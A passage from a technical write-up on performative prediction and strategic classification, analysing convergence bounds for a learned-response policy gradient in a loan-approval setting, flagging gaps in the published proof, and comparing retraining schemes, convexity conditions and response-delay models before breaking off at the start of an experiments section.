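- **A good estimate of τ.** The error of τ̂, averaged over the warm-up reports, is at most e_τ.
- **A well-behaved V.** V is concave in θ, meaning that it never curves upwards, and its gradient changes by at most l per unit of θ.

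The bound holds for any η below 2/l. At η = 1/l, one of its terms vanishes and the rest simplifies to

min over t of ‖∇V(θ_t)‖² ≤ 4lB_τ/T + G_E² + κ² log(1/δ₁)/n,

where T is the number of rounds and n the number of applicants in each.

The term 4lB_τ/T reflects how many rounds the bank needs to raise V. V can't rise by more than 2B_τ in total, and each step from a point with a large gradient raises it by at least a certain amount, so the gradient can't stay large for many rounds. For the two-value bank, with a and b as the parameters, B_τ is 1 and l is about 1.32, so after 70 rounds this term is 0.075.

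The term κ² log(1/δ₁)/n accounts for the noise from seeing only n applicants per round. κ is a constant, and δ₁ is the chance that the noise in one batch exceeds the bound.

The term G_E² is a floor. G_E limits the systematic error in the estimated gradient:

G_E = e_τ · G_π(1 + G_p√|U|)/ι + e · B_τG_π√|U| · (G_p/ι² + G_K√|U|/ι).

In this formula, e is the average error of q, |U| is the number of levels of u, and G_K depends on the kernel. T doesn't appear in it, so more rounds don't help. The bank fits q and τ̂ during the warm-up and then carries their errors into every step.

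The floor can be high. Suppose the two-value bank knows τ exactly, its q is wrong by only 0.01 on average, and G_K is 1. Then G_E is 0.24 if ι is 0.25, and 1.2 if ι is 0.1. The true gradient when the bank approves everyone has size 0.95, which is less than 1.2, so with ι = 0.1 the theorem doesn't rule out the bank staying at that policy.

The bound applies to the best of the T rounds, but the bank can't tell which round that was because it can't observe the true gradient. The proof also bounds the average over rounds, so picking a round at random is reasonable. The theorem assumes a fixed step size and doesn't cover Adagrad, which Chen and colleagues recommend. They also point out that ordinary neural networks generally lie outside a kernel space, which is why they tried a Gaussian process as the response model.

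### How the proof works

The proof has six steps:

1. The gradient estimated from n applicants is close to its average over the whole population.
2. The remaining error has two sources: τ̂ differs from τ, and ∇log q differs from ∇log p. The slope of ζ in θ adds no error, because the bank knows its own policy.
3. The gap ∇log p − ∇log q equals ∇p · (q − p)/(pq) + (∇p − ∇q)/q. The lower bound ι keeps the denominators away from zero.
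4. Lemma 1 limits the slope gap ‖∇p − ∇q‖ to G_K√|U| times the norm of p − q.
5. Lemma 2 limits the average size of p − q. Training brings the cross-entropy to within about 1/√n of its minimum. An error of size e in the probabilities raises the cross-entropy by at least 2e², so e shrinks like n^(−1/4).
6. With η = 1/l, each step raises V by at least (‖∇V‖² − ‖error‖²)/(2l). The total rise is at most 2B_τ, and adding up the rounds gives the theorem.

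Chen and colleagues make two slips that are easy to correct. In step 6, they drop the products of the batch noise and the gradient. Restoring them at most doubles G_E² and the noise term. They also give the probability that the bound holds as 1 − Tδ₁δ₂, where δ₂ is the chance of a bad fit. But one bad batch or one bad fit is enough to break the bound, so the guaranteed probability is 1 − Tδ₁ − δ₂. With 70 rounds and both chances at 1%, the guarantee is 29% instead of 99.3%. Lowering δ₁ to 0.01/70 raises it to 98% and roughly doubles the noise term.

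### A small error can hide a wrong slope

The gap between steps 4 and 5 is more serious. Lemma 1 requires the norm of p − q, but the proof uses the pointwise error |p − q| instead. A small norm implies a small pointwise error, but not the reverse.

The earlier zigzag response model was never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope swung between −0.5 and 1.5. The smoothness assumption excludes the zigzag because it has corners, but a smooth ripple can have the same problem. Suppose the fitted model adds sin(kg)/k to the true share of applicants reporting 1, where g is the gap between the two approval chances. With k = 1,000, the model is never wrong by more than 0.001, but its slope still swings between −0.5 and 1.5. When the bank approves everyone, the derivative with respect to a is 0.1 − 0.8s, where s is the estimated slope, so the bank could compute anything from −1.1 to 0.5 when the true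 value is −0.3.

The smoothness assumption doesn't exclude these ripples, because a kernel space can contain all of them. But they can be detected by their norm, because a function whose slope reaches 1 has a norm of at least 1/G_K, however small its values are (Lemma 1).

Chen and colleagues don't address this gap. Our own repair needs two extra conditions. The norm of the fitted model must stay below a fixed limit as the data grow, which a penalty on the norm can ensure. The approval chances in the training data must also cover their whole range, with no thinly populated regions.

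The limit on the norm also limits how sharply p − q can curve, because the theorem already assumes a kernel that is smooth enough. Call the largest second derivative M, and take two inputs a distance h apart. If p − q is at most e in size at both, its average slope between them is at most 2e/h. Its slope at either end differs from this average by at most Mh/2. The slope error is therefore at most 2e/h + Mh/2, and choosing h = 2√(e/M) gives

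slope error ≤ 2√(Me).

This is a version of Landau's inequality, which bounds a function's slope by its size and curvature. With M = 1 and e = 0.01, the slope is wrong by at most 0.2. The true slope is 0.5, so the bank's estimate is at least 0.3, and any estimate above 0.125 gives the right sign for a. The ripple sin(kg)/k has M = k, so the bound is 2 for every k. This is consistent with the ripple's slope, which reaches 1 however large k is.

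Lemma 2 controls the average error instead of the largest one. The same argument works for averages with a slightly larger constant, but the slope error shrinks more slowly. If e shrinks like n^(−1/4), the slope error shrinks like n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many applicants instead of 16. Halving the floor G_E² then takes 16 times as many applicants instead of four. With a smoother kernel, and if the fourth derivatives are also bounded, the rate improves to n^(−3/16), and halving the slope error takes about 40 times as many applicants.

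The coverage condition also fixes a second problem. Lemma 2 holds for the approval chances that people faced in the warm-up. Chen and colleagues extend it to later rounds by arguing that, because of ι, any report that is possible under one policy is possible under all of them. This argument works for τ̂, which depends on the report, but not for q, which depends on ζ, because a new policy can give people approval chances that nobody faced before. If the gap never exceeded 0.7 in the warm-up, the data contain no information about a gap of 0.9, whatever ι is.

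Even with full coverage, the average error over the training data can be a poor guide to the error under a new policy. The new policy may give almost everyone the same approval chances, and then the error at that single point matters. With five levels of u and only the second derivatives bounded, the guaranteed rate for the slope at a single point falls to n^(−1/28). At that rate, halving the error would take about 268 million times as much data, so the only practical option is to refit q as the policy changes.

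### Errors in the treatment effect that cancel

The assumption about τ̂ is too weak because it concerns the *signed* average error, in which overestimates cancel underestimates. Suppose the two-value bank ignores u and estimates that every loan is worth 0.6, the average return when it approves everyone. It overestimates τ(0) by 0.4 and underestimates τ(1) by 0.4. Half the applicants report each value, so e_τ is zero. But the bank computes the derivative with respect to a, τ(0) − τ(1)/2, as 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, when its true value is −0.3.

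The proof goes wrong in the step from the warm-up reports to those under a later policy. It reweights each person's error by how much more common their report has become, then replaces every weight with its maximum, 1/ι. That is valid only if all the errors have the same sign. Assuming that the average *absolute* error is small fixes the proof; in this example that average is 0.4. The stronger assumption adds little in practice, because statisticians usually bound the mean squared error of such estimates, and its square root is at least as large as the average absolute error.

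### The lower bound on response probabilities

With ten levels of u, the ten probabilities add to 1, so the smallest, ι, is at most 0.1 and 1/ι² is at least 100. The floor contains the square of G_E, so the factor there is squared, to at least 10,000. With 20 levels, the squared factor is at least 160,000.

The assumption can also exclude the bank's best policy, a = 0 and b = 1, under which everyone reports 1 and a report of 0 has probability zero. If the maximum cost of moving is 1.1 instead of 1, 4.5% of applicants still report 0, and 1/ι² is 484. When everyone has the same cost and best-responds, whole levels can empty at once, so the response jumps instead of changing smoothly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover such cases.

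They suggest that some people never change their feature, whatever the policy, which would keep every level occupied. For ι = 0.01 and ten levels, such people would have to make up at least a tenth of the applicants facing any given ζ, with at least 1% of those applicants at each level. That may be realistic for credit scores. If it isn't, Chen and colleagues suggest that a bank with full control over what applicants learn could keep a random few uninformed of the policy. This has the same effect if enough applicants start at each level.

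Part of the dependence on ι comes from the proof, because Step 3 bounds the error at each report separately. Each report u occurs with probability p, so averaging over reports first cancels one division by p. The exact-sum form of the gradient, which sums over all values of u instead of sampling them, has no logarithm, so it removes more of the dependence. The table shows the factor by which each kind of error grows, with the lowest possible factor for ten levels in brackets.

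| Error in | Published bound | Averaging over reports first | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response probabilities | 1/ι² (100) | 1/ι (10) | no effect |
| Response slopes | 1/ι (10) | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment effect | 1/ι (10) | 1/ι (10) | 1/ι (10) |

The last row stays the same because the bank learns what a loan is worth at a given value of u only from people who report that value. A smaller dependence remains in Lemma 2 because the cross-entropy changes very fast when a probability is near zero. Fitting q by squared error would avoid that.

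### When a critical point is a good policy

If V is concave, every critical point is a best policy. A small gradient then implies a small loss, because V falls short of its maximum by at most the size of the gradient times the distance to the best θ. Chen and colleagues assume concavity, which they describe as standard practice, but acknowledge that the problem is non-convex in general.

The assumption that V is concave is untenable for a neural network. A concave function that isn't constant must fall without limit in some direction, but V can never fall below −B_τ. If the weights can take any value, the theorem's assumptions can therefore all hold only if V is constant. Restricting the weights to a limited region doesn't help much. Reordering the hidden units of a network leaves its policy unchanged, so if V were concave, averaging the weights over all orderings would give a policy at least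 as good. That average makes all the units in a layer identical, so a network with 50 units per layer could do no better than one with a single unit per layer. The proof never uses concavity, so the theorem still limits the gradient without it, but a small gradient then implies nothing about earnings.

In the two-value bank example, suppose a and b are each the sigmoid of one parameter and both equal 0.99. The sigmoids are almost flat there, so the gradient in the two parameters has size only 0.009. The policy is very close to a critical point in the theorem's sense, but it earns the bank 0.59 when it could earn 1.0.

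Miller and colleagues looked for conditions under which the problem is convex. They minimise a loss, so convexity plays the role of concavity. Their conditions involve γ, the curvature of the loss in θ; β, how fast the loss's gradient changes as a data point moves; and ε, how far the data move per unit change in θ. They also need a new condition, *mixture dominance*, which applies when a weighted average of two models is deployed. Any fixed model must do at least as well on the resulting data as on a mixture, with the same weights, of the data that the two models would have produced.

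Under these conditions, the loss with the response included has a curvature of at least γ − 2εβ, so it is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β). In Perdomo and colleagues' example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, γ and β are both 2 for squared error, so the curvature is at least 2 − 4ε. The expected error is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², whose second derivative is exactly 2 − 4ε.

Retraining converges for ε up to γ/β, twice the convexity limit of γ/(2β). Between the two limits, retraining can converge to the worst model available, as in the echo-chamber example with ε = 0.75. The convexity limit can't be raised in general, because above it convexity can fail even when all the other conditions hold. The theorem doesn't help the bank, whose objective is linear in a and b. This makes γ zero, so the theorem covers only the case where people don't respond to the policy at all.

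People who don't respond make convexity easier to achieve. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data in which a share α comes from a source that the model doesn't affect. The curvature is then at least γ − 2(1 − α)εβ, so if the model doesn't affect half the data, it can affect the other half twice as strongly with the same bound. The stubborn applicants who keep ι above zero would therefore also help with convexity.

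Some kinds of response leave the problem convex however strong they are. Miller and colleagues proved this for certain losses when the data shift or stretch in proportion to θ, and Cyffers and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers. For example, suppose the data are normal with mean εθ and variance 1, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The expected loss is ½(ε − 1)²θ² plus a constant, which is convex for every ε. Retraining multiplies θ by ε each round, so it diverges when ε is above 1, even though the problem is easy to solve.

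For shifts of this kind, they propose a two-stage method. The deployer first tries out random models and estimates the shift by regression, then collects data under θ = 0 and minimises the loss predicted by the estimated shift. Getting within Δ of the best loss with d parameters takes on the order of d/Δ samples, compared with d²/Δ² for a black-box method. With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is about a thousand samples compared with a million, ignoring constants. In a simulation where loan applicants responded by a linear shift, as the method assumes, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while the black-box method was still improving after a million.

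Without convexity, one can usually guarantee convergence only to a critical point. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* gives such a guarantee for many kinds of data, including counts and yes-or-no outcomes. It also proves that the loss is smooth, which Chen and colleagues assume.

### Adding a penalty until the guarantee holds

A deployer can also make the problem better behaved by changing the objective. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that acts repeatedly in an environment whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy. They add λ times the *entropy* of the policy's choices to the reward. Entropy is larger when the choices are more random.

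The two-value bank can use the same bonus by adding λ times the entropy of each approval decision to V. A λ of one third is enough to make the sum concave in a and b. With that λ, the sum has a single peak near a = 0.21 and b = 0.98, where the bank earns 0.88. That is 0.12 less than the best policy earns, but gradient ascent on the sum reaches this peak from any starting point, including the policy that approves everyone and earns 0.6.

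For the repeated setting, Chen and Huang proved that for any two policies π₀ and π₁,

value(π₁) ≤ value(π₀) + G(π₀)/D − (μ/2)‖π₁ − π₀‖².

G(π₀) is the largest gain that the gradient at π₀ predicts for a move to any other policy. D is the smallest discounted share of time that any policy spends in any state. μ grows with λ and shrinks as the environment responds more strongly. If μ ≥ 0, a policy with G = 0 is optimal, even if the objective is not concave. If μ < 0, such a policy can fall short of the optimum by up to |μ| times the number of states.

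The condition on μ is extremely strict. With ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, D is at most 0.1. Even if the rewards don't respond, μ can then be non-negative only if the transition probabilities change by less than about two millionths per unit of change in the policy. Above that limit, a larger λ doesn't help, because λ also multiplies the penalty for the response. The constants are worst-case, so the guarantee may hold much more widely than the formula suggests, but a deployer couldn't use the formula to check whether it does.

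Their algorithm estimates the gradient by deploying random variations of the policy. To get within Δ of the best value, it needs about Δ^(−4) policy evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, each accurate to about Δ². Since halving the error usually takes four times the data, each evaluation needs about Δ^(−4) records. Halving Δ therefore takes 16 times as many policy evaluations and 256 times as many records in total. Earlier results for this setting guaranteed only convergence to a stable policy. The theorem treats each probability in the policy as a separate parameter, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

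### What a wrong response model costs

Lin and Zrnic's plug-in method avoids gradients by deploying the policy with the highest value under the fitted response model. If every policy's estimated value is within m of its true value, the deployed policy's true value is at most 2m below the best policy's. This is because the deployed policy's true value is at least its estimate minus m, and its estimate is at least as high as the best policy's estimate, which is at least the best policy's true value minus m.

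This argument holds when the estimated values are accurate, even if their slopes are not. With the ripple sin(100g)/100, the two-value bank's estimate of V is never wrong by more than 0.01, so the policy with the highest estimate earns within 0.02 of the best, even though the ripple can reverse the sign of the gradient. But the bank has to find the highest point of an estimate with many small peaks, which is easy with two parameters and practically impossible to guarantee with thousands. The response model must also be accurate for every policy under consideration, including those far from the data, whereas a gradient step requires accuracy only near the current policy.

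Lin and Zrnic measure the error from assuming the wrong form of model by η, the largest gap between the probability that the best-fitting model gives to any event and the true probability. If losses are at most B in size, the wrong form adds at most 4Bη to the loss. If 95% of people behave as the model predicts and the other 5% do anything, η is at most 0.05 and the added loss is at most 0.2B. For the two-value bank, where B is 1, this limit is 0.2, half what the bank would gain by moving from approving everyone to the best policy.

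Another common mistake is to model a feature as fixed when people can change it in response to the policy. If the policy puts weight on that feature, the resulting loss grows with the size of the missing response and with the largest weight the deployer might use.

Their simulations show the floor. In one, the data shifted by a linear plus a quadratic function of θ, but the model had only the linear part. In another, the cost of changing features grew with the distance to the power 2.5 or 3, but the model assumed the square. In both, the excess loss of the model-based method dropped quickly and then levelled off above zero, at a higher level when the model was more wrong. The black-box method improved slowly throughout, but it has no such floor, so with enough data it would overtake the method that uses the wrong model.

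A deployer may care about how close the chosen policy is to the best one, as well as about its loss. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds this distance by assuming that either the true loss or the modelled one is strongly convex. The assumption is more reasonable for the modelled loss, because the deployer can examine it directly. If its curvature is at least c, the bound of 4Bη implies that the chosen and best policies are at most √(8Bη/c) apart. With B = 1, η = 0.05 and c = 1, that distance is 0.63, so the parameters can be far from the best ones even though the loss is within 0.2 of the minimum.

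## Whether repeated deployment settles down

A bank that updates its policy every round for years has three separate concerns: whether the policy stops changing, whether it stops at a good policy, and whether that policy stays good when people's behaviour drifts. The two-value bank that refits after every round approves everyone after one refit and never changes its policy again, but it earns 0.6 when it could earn 1.0.

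### When retraining stops moving

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ < 1. The constants are the same as in the convexity condition: ε limits how far the data move per unit change in θ, β limits how fast the loss's gradient changes as a data point moves, and γ is the curvature of the loss. For this result, β must also limit how fast the gradient changes with θ, and the loss must have curvature γ at every data point. The *earth mover's distance* measures how far the data move, as the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

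The proof compares two models, θ and θ′. Refitting on the data from each would produce the models G(θ) and G(θ′).

1. G(θ′) minimises the loss on the data from θ′, so the gradient of that loss is zero there.
2. Replace those data with the data from θ. They differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the gradient at G(θ′) is now at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
3. The loss curves by at least γ, so its new minimum, G(θ), lies within βε‖θ − θ′‖/γ of G(θ′).

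Each refit therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, the models converge to a single point. In the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.2, so each refit cuts the remaining distance by a factor of five. Starting from 0, the forecaster chooses 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. The theorem guarantees that the distance falls by a factor of 100 after about 9 refits at a ratio of 0.5, and after about 46 at a ratio of 0.9.

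People who ignore the model make the condition easier to meet. Lee and Zrnic proved that if at least a share α of the data comes from people who never respond, the ratio falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ.

Repeated deployment also converges if the deployer takes one plain gradient step per round instead of refitting fully, but the proof requires a weaker response, with ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)) and a learning rate η of at most 2/(β + γ). For the coin at the largest allowed learning rate, this means ε below 0.2, although gradient steps at that rate converge for any ε between 0 and 1.

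With finite samples, the models only reach a neighbourhood of the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of samples per round that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so with ten-dimensional data, halving the size of the neighbourhood takes about 1,000 times as many people. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which applies the same condition, reduces the noise by averaging only the later models, because averaging from the start would keep too much of the initial model. Inexact computation also leaves the models in a neighbourhood of the stable point. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, retrain against the worst distribution near the observed data, and their method reaches the stable point exactly only if it finds that worst distribution exactly.

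Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is within 2L_zε/γ of the best one, where L_z is how fast the loss changes as the data move. This bound is small when people respond weakly, but it doesn't rule out cases like the echo-chamber example.

### Policies that flip back and forth

The bank's objective has no curvature, so γ is zero and the condition can't hold. Izzo and colleagues give a simple example of what can then happen. The deployer chooses θ between −1 and 1 and has a loss of θz, where z is normally distributed with mean a₁θ + a₀. Because the mean of z depends on θ, the expected loss is a₁θ² + a₀θ, which for positive a₁ is lowest at θ = −a₀/(2a₁).

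A full refit treats the current mean of z as fixed. If the mean is positive, the best choice is θ = −1, and if it is negative, the best choice is θ = 1. Suppose a₁ > a₀ ≥ 0. At θ = 1 the mean is a₁ + a₀, which is positive, so the deployer switches to θ = −1. There the mean is a₀ − a₁, which is negative, so the deployer switches back, and the policy alternates between the two values forever.

Gradient retraining moves θ in small steps opposite in sign to the current mean, so it can settle only where the mean is zero, at θ = −a₀/a₁. This is twice as far from zero as the best θ, and the expected loss there is always 0, the same as choosing θ = 0 and ignoring the data. The table uses a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0.5.

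| Method | Where θ ends up | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Alternates between 1 and −1 | 1.5, then 0.5 |
| Gradient retraining | −0.5 | 0 |
| Full retraining with a penalty of 0.75θ² | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Gradient with the response term | −0.25 | −0.0625 |

The penalty in the third row adds a curvature of 1.5, which lowers the ratio to 1/1.5, so retraining converges. The result is also close to the best choice, but only because the best choice happens to lie between the stable choice and zero. Perdomo and colleagues recommend such a penalty when the loss is convex but not strongly convex. They also show, with almost the same example, that without curvature retraining can flip forever, no matter how weakly people respond.

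Sometimes repeated deployment cannot settle because no prediction is stable. Suppose the deployer predicts a number θ between 0 and 1 under squared loss, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Refitting then gives 0 after any prediction of at least ½ and 1 after any lower prediction, so the prediction always changes. Such jumps in outcomes are common where a decision depends on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and the graduation rate jumps at that point.

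A stable model can be hard to find even when one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding equilibria in games, and no fast general method for solving them is known.

### Stability on average

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the deployer randomise. Suppose the deployer runs a *no-regret* algorithm, whose average loss over many rounds is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight on the same data. Then picking one of its past models at random is stable, meaning that on the data these models produced together, no single model would have done better by more than the algorithm's regret divided by the number of rounds T. The theorem requires no assumptions about how people respond.

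The proof is short because no-regret algorithms keep their guarantee even when an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model, and a population that responds to the model is one such opponent. The remaining difference between the people who arrived and the population they came from averages out to zero.

In the example with no stable point, the predictions settle down if the deployer refits on all past outcomes instead of only the latest. They run 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, and approach ½, which is also the best prediction. For losses with curvature, this kind of retraining is guaranteed to work, and the shortfall after T rounds shrinks roughly like 1/T. For convex losses without curvature, gradient steps of shrinking size work, and the shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

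The bank's objective is linear, so the theorem covers it. But plain gradient steps lead the bank to approve everyone, and the mixture of its past policies ends up doing the same. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible loss, and they leave open the question of when stable solutions are also optimal. The theorem explains why ordinary retraining seldom runs out of control, but it gives a deployer no reason to leave out the response term.

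### Where a response-aware gradient comes to rest

A deployer who follows an estimated gradient ĝ, response included, stops where ĝ is zero. The true gradient there equals the estimation error. If V is strongly concave, with a downward curvature of at least α, the gradient at a distance r from the best policy is at least αr. The resting point therefore satisfies

distance from the best policy ≤ (gradient error at the resting point)/α,

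and the lost value is at most (gradient error)²/(2α). This is the third step of the retraining proof again, with the estimation error in place of the shift in the data.

A moderately wrong response model is a small problem when the objective is well curved. For the seller whose average demand is 6.55 − 1.5 × price, revenue curves downwards with a constant curvature of 3, and the best price is 2.18. If the seller believes that demand falls by only 1.2 per unit of price, the estimated gradient is 6.55 − 1.5p − 1.2p, which is zero at p = 2.43. The gradient error there is 0.3 × 2.43 = 0.73, and dividing it by the curvature gives 0.24, exactly the distance from the best price. The seller loses about 1% of revenue. If the seller ignores the response altogether, the price settles at 4.37, where the gradient error is 6.55. That price is twice the best one and brings in no revenue.

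The bank's V is not concave, so its policy ends in a corner, where small errors do not move it. At the best policy, a = 0 and b = 1, the true derivative with respect to a is −0.5. An error smaller than 0.5 in the estimated derivative does not change its sign, so the bank keeps this policy. But the bank can also get stuck at a corner with a bad policy, such as approving everyone, which it keeps doing if its estimate of the response is below 0.125.

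### How large a step is safe

A resting point is useful only if the process returns to it after a disturbance. Suppose the estimated gradient near this point falls by h for every unit that θ rises. A step of size η then multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1 − ηh, so the process settles if η is between 0 and 2/h. If η is above 2/h, each step overshoots by more than the last.

The learning rate limit is 0.67 for a seller who knows the true slope (h = 3) and 1.33 for a seller who uses the plain gradient (h = 1.5). A learning rate of 1 halves the error each round with the plain gradient, but doubles it each round once the response term is added. A deployer who tunes the learning rate during a plain-gradient warm-up may therefore choose one that makes the error grow after the switch.

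With many parameters, h becomes a matrix, and the condition applies to each of its eigenvalues. For the true gradient, these are real because it is the gradient of a single function V. An estimated gradient needn't be the gradient of any function, so its matrix can have complex pairs of eigenvalues h ± ki, where h is now the real part. These make the policy spiral, and the step size must be below 2h/(h² + k²). With h = 1, this limit is 2 when k = 0 and 0.2 when k = 3. If h is negative, no step size works.

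### Old gradients and old response models

Momentum makes settling slower. Suppose the seller uses a learning rate of 0.3. Without momentum, each round removes 90% of the remaining error in the price. If the seller instead follows a running average that gives 90% of the weight to past gradients, the price swings above and below the best one in a cycle of about 21 rounds, and after 20 rounds the swings are still about a third of their original size. Momentum can cause the same swings in ordinary training, where they waste only computing time, but here the seller charges real customers the wrong price while the swings last.

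If the deployer never refits the response model, the resulting failure is harder to notice. Suppose a competitor opens and demand now falls by 2.5 per unit of price, while the seller's model still says 1.5. The best price is now 1.31. The seller sees the lower demand through the direct term and cuts the price, but stops at 1.64 and loses about 6% of the possible revenue. The price looks settled, and the estimated gradient doesn't reveal the error. Chen and colleagues' algorithm can fail in this way, and Adagrad's shrinking steps make its policy increasingly slow to adapt to changes.

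The deployer can remedy this by refitting on recent rounds, but has to keep some deliberate variation in the policy, or keep older records and give them less weight. Once a policy has settled, everybody in its records faces nearly the same approval chances, so a slope estimated from those records is mostly noise. Refitting on recent data alone could then move a good policy away from where it had settled.

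Retraining can also follow a stable point that drifts, but with a lag. If the stable point moves by at most Δ per round and each refit multiplies the distance to it by ρ, the lag stays within about Δ/(1 − ρ). This bound is 2Δ when ρ is 0.5 and 10Δ when ρ is 0.9, so a deployer whose retraining barely converges will also be slow to follow outside changes.

### People who adjust gradually

So far we have assumed that everyone responds fully within one round. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) drops this assumption. A loan applicant, for example, needs time to open new credit lines, so the data depend on both the current policy and people's state after the previous round. The average feature is μ_t = m(θ_t, μ_{t−1}), and if the policy stays the same, μ_t approaches a long-run value μ*(θ).

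When people adjust gradually, one round of deployment shows only part of their response. Suppose the seller's customers close 20% of the gap to their long-run demand each round. A price rise of 0.1 then lowers demand by 0.03 in the first round and by 0.15 eventually. A seller who treats the first drop as the whole response estimates that demand falls by 0.3 per unit of price instead of 1.5, and settles at a price of 3.64, where revenue is 44% below its maximum.

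The long-run slope follows from the short-run ones. At the long-run value, μ* = m(θ, μ*). Differentiating both sides with respect to θ and solving gives

dμ*/dθ = (I − ∂₂m)⁻¹ ∂₁m,

where ∂₁m is the immediate effect of the policy and ∂₂m is how much of the previous state carries over. For the seller, these are −0.3 and 0.8, and −0.3/(1 − 0.8) = −1.5. Their method estimates both by regressing the changes in μ on the changes in the policy and in the previous μ, over at least twice as many past rounds as there are parameters. It then takes a gradient step as if everyone had finished responding. Small steps give people time to catch up while training continues, and a little random noise in each step keeps the data varied enough for the regression.

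The smallest squared gradient over T deployments provably shrinks like T^(−1/5), down to a floor set by the error in μ. At that rate, halving it takes 32 times as many deployments. The method did much better in simulations. In one, the influence of people's earlier state took 64 rounds to fall by 99%, yet the method got close to the best policy within 50 deployments. In a spam test, it found the best filter in six deployments, while gradient retraining ended with a loss about 10% higher. Methods that waited for the population to settle after each change also found the best filter, but more slowly. The simulated data followed the assumed type of distribution, and people always forgot the past steadily enough for a long-run value to exist.

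A learned classifier could use the same idea by taking the previous round's approval chances as extra inputs. That doubles the number of inputs, and the bank would need policies that changed at different speeds to separate the effects of the old chances from those of the new ones.

### Who moves first

If people take time to respond, the deployer can choose to update faster or slower than they do. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that this choice determines who leads. A bank that keeps its policy for years leads, because applicants adapt to a rule that will still be in place when they apply. A spam filter that retrains every few hours follows spammers who change tactics once a week, because it adapts to each tactic before they switch to the next. Ride-hailing drivers have exploited a pricing algorithm that follows them.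 They logged off together, waited for the algorithm to raise fares, and logged on again.

Following can be better for both sides. In one example, a firm predicts an outcome by linear regression, and the true coefficient is 1. People can shift their features by at most 2 to raise their predictions, without changing their outcomes.

| | Distance people move | Firm's weight on the feature | Rise in people's predictions | Firm's loss |
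|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the firm leads, people move as far as they can, because the weight is already set and rewards every extra unit. When people lead, they know that moving further will make the firm cut the weight, so they stop at 1. Zrnic and colleagues also proved that, in a logistic regression where only the unfavoured class can move, neither side is worse off when people lead. In simulations, both sides did better with people leading in some settings and equally well under either order in others, such as when people could move only a little.

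The result depends on people acting together, because the model gives the whole population one shared movement. A single applicant's movement has no effect on the firm's next refit, so applicants acting separately would each still move by 2. The firm would then choose a weight of 0.2, which returns both sides to the first row. Drivers can coordinate through a group chat, but coordination is much harder for mortgage applicants. The regression in the example also lacks a constant term, and adding one would let the firm subtract a shift that everybody makes.

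The strategic policy gradient puts the deployer in the lead, so it needs people to finish responding before each update. A platform that retrains hourly on customers who adapt monthly has to slow down or model the delay. (A college with limited places has to wait for its admission cutoff to settle as well.)

### Costs that depend on past policies

A policy can also change the cost of responding to it. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a college that knows this year's rule will affect next year's costs, but not exactly how much. The college picks the rule with the lowest total loss over both years, assuming the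 worst costs each rule could lead to. The table compares this college with one that ignores the effect, in simulations based on real test scores.

| Per 100 applicants | Ignoring the effect | Anticipating it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, first year | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Wrong decisions, second year | 23.7 | 7.4 |
| Unqualified applicants gaming the rule, first year | 24.6 | 13.4 |
| Unqualified applicants gaming the rule, second year | 16.5 | 2.3 |

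The college gives up a little accuracy in the first year to make gaming harder in the second. Alhanouti and colleagues chose how strongly the rule affects the difficulty of gaming, and the college knows the form of that effect, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real admissions. The model also covers only two years, too short to show whether a longer sequence of rules would settle or cycle.

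Such costs mean that the deployer's own policy puts a learned response model's records out of date, even if nothing else changes. If a college dropped its test requirement and later brought it back, scores would be easier to raise than its old records suggest.

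## How the learned-response method performed in tests

The convergence theorems don't show how well a policy performs, so the case for the strategic policy gradient depends on experiments. Chen and colleagues ran one set on an artificial population and another on real loan records. In both, the agents' responses come from a formula.

### An artificial population

Each round brings 3,000 new agents with 20 fixed features and one manipulable feature u, with five levels numbered 0 to 4. The treatment effect is a weighted sum in which the level of u contributes −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5 and the fixed features add an amount that varies from person to person. For every agent, moving one level is as undesirable as losing 0.1 in approval probability. The policy is a neural network with 1,351 parameters, and the warm-up takes 30 of the 100 rounds.

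The tests compared the strategic policy gradient with the plain policy gradient, a cutoff rule and an end-to-end version. The *cutoff rule* treats everyone whose true treatment effect is positive, which would be the best policy if nobody responded to it. The *end-to-end* version is the same as the strategic policy gradient, except that its response model takes θ as input instead of the evaluation vector ζ. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

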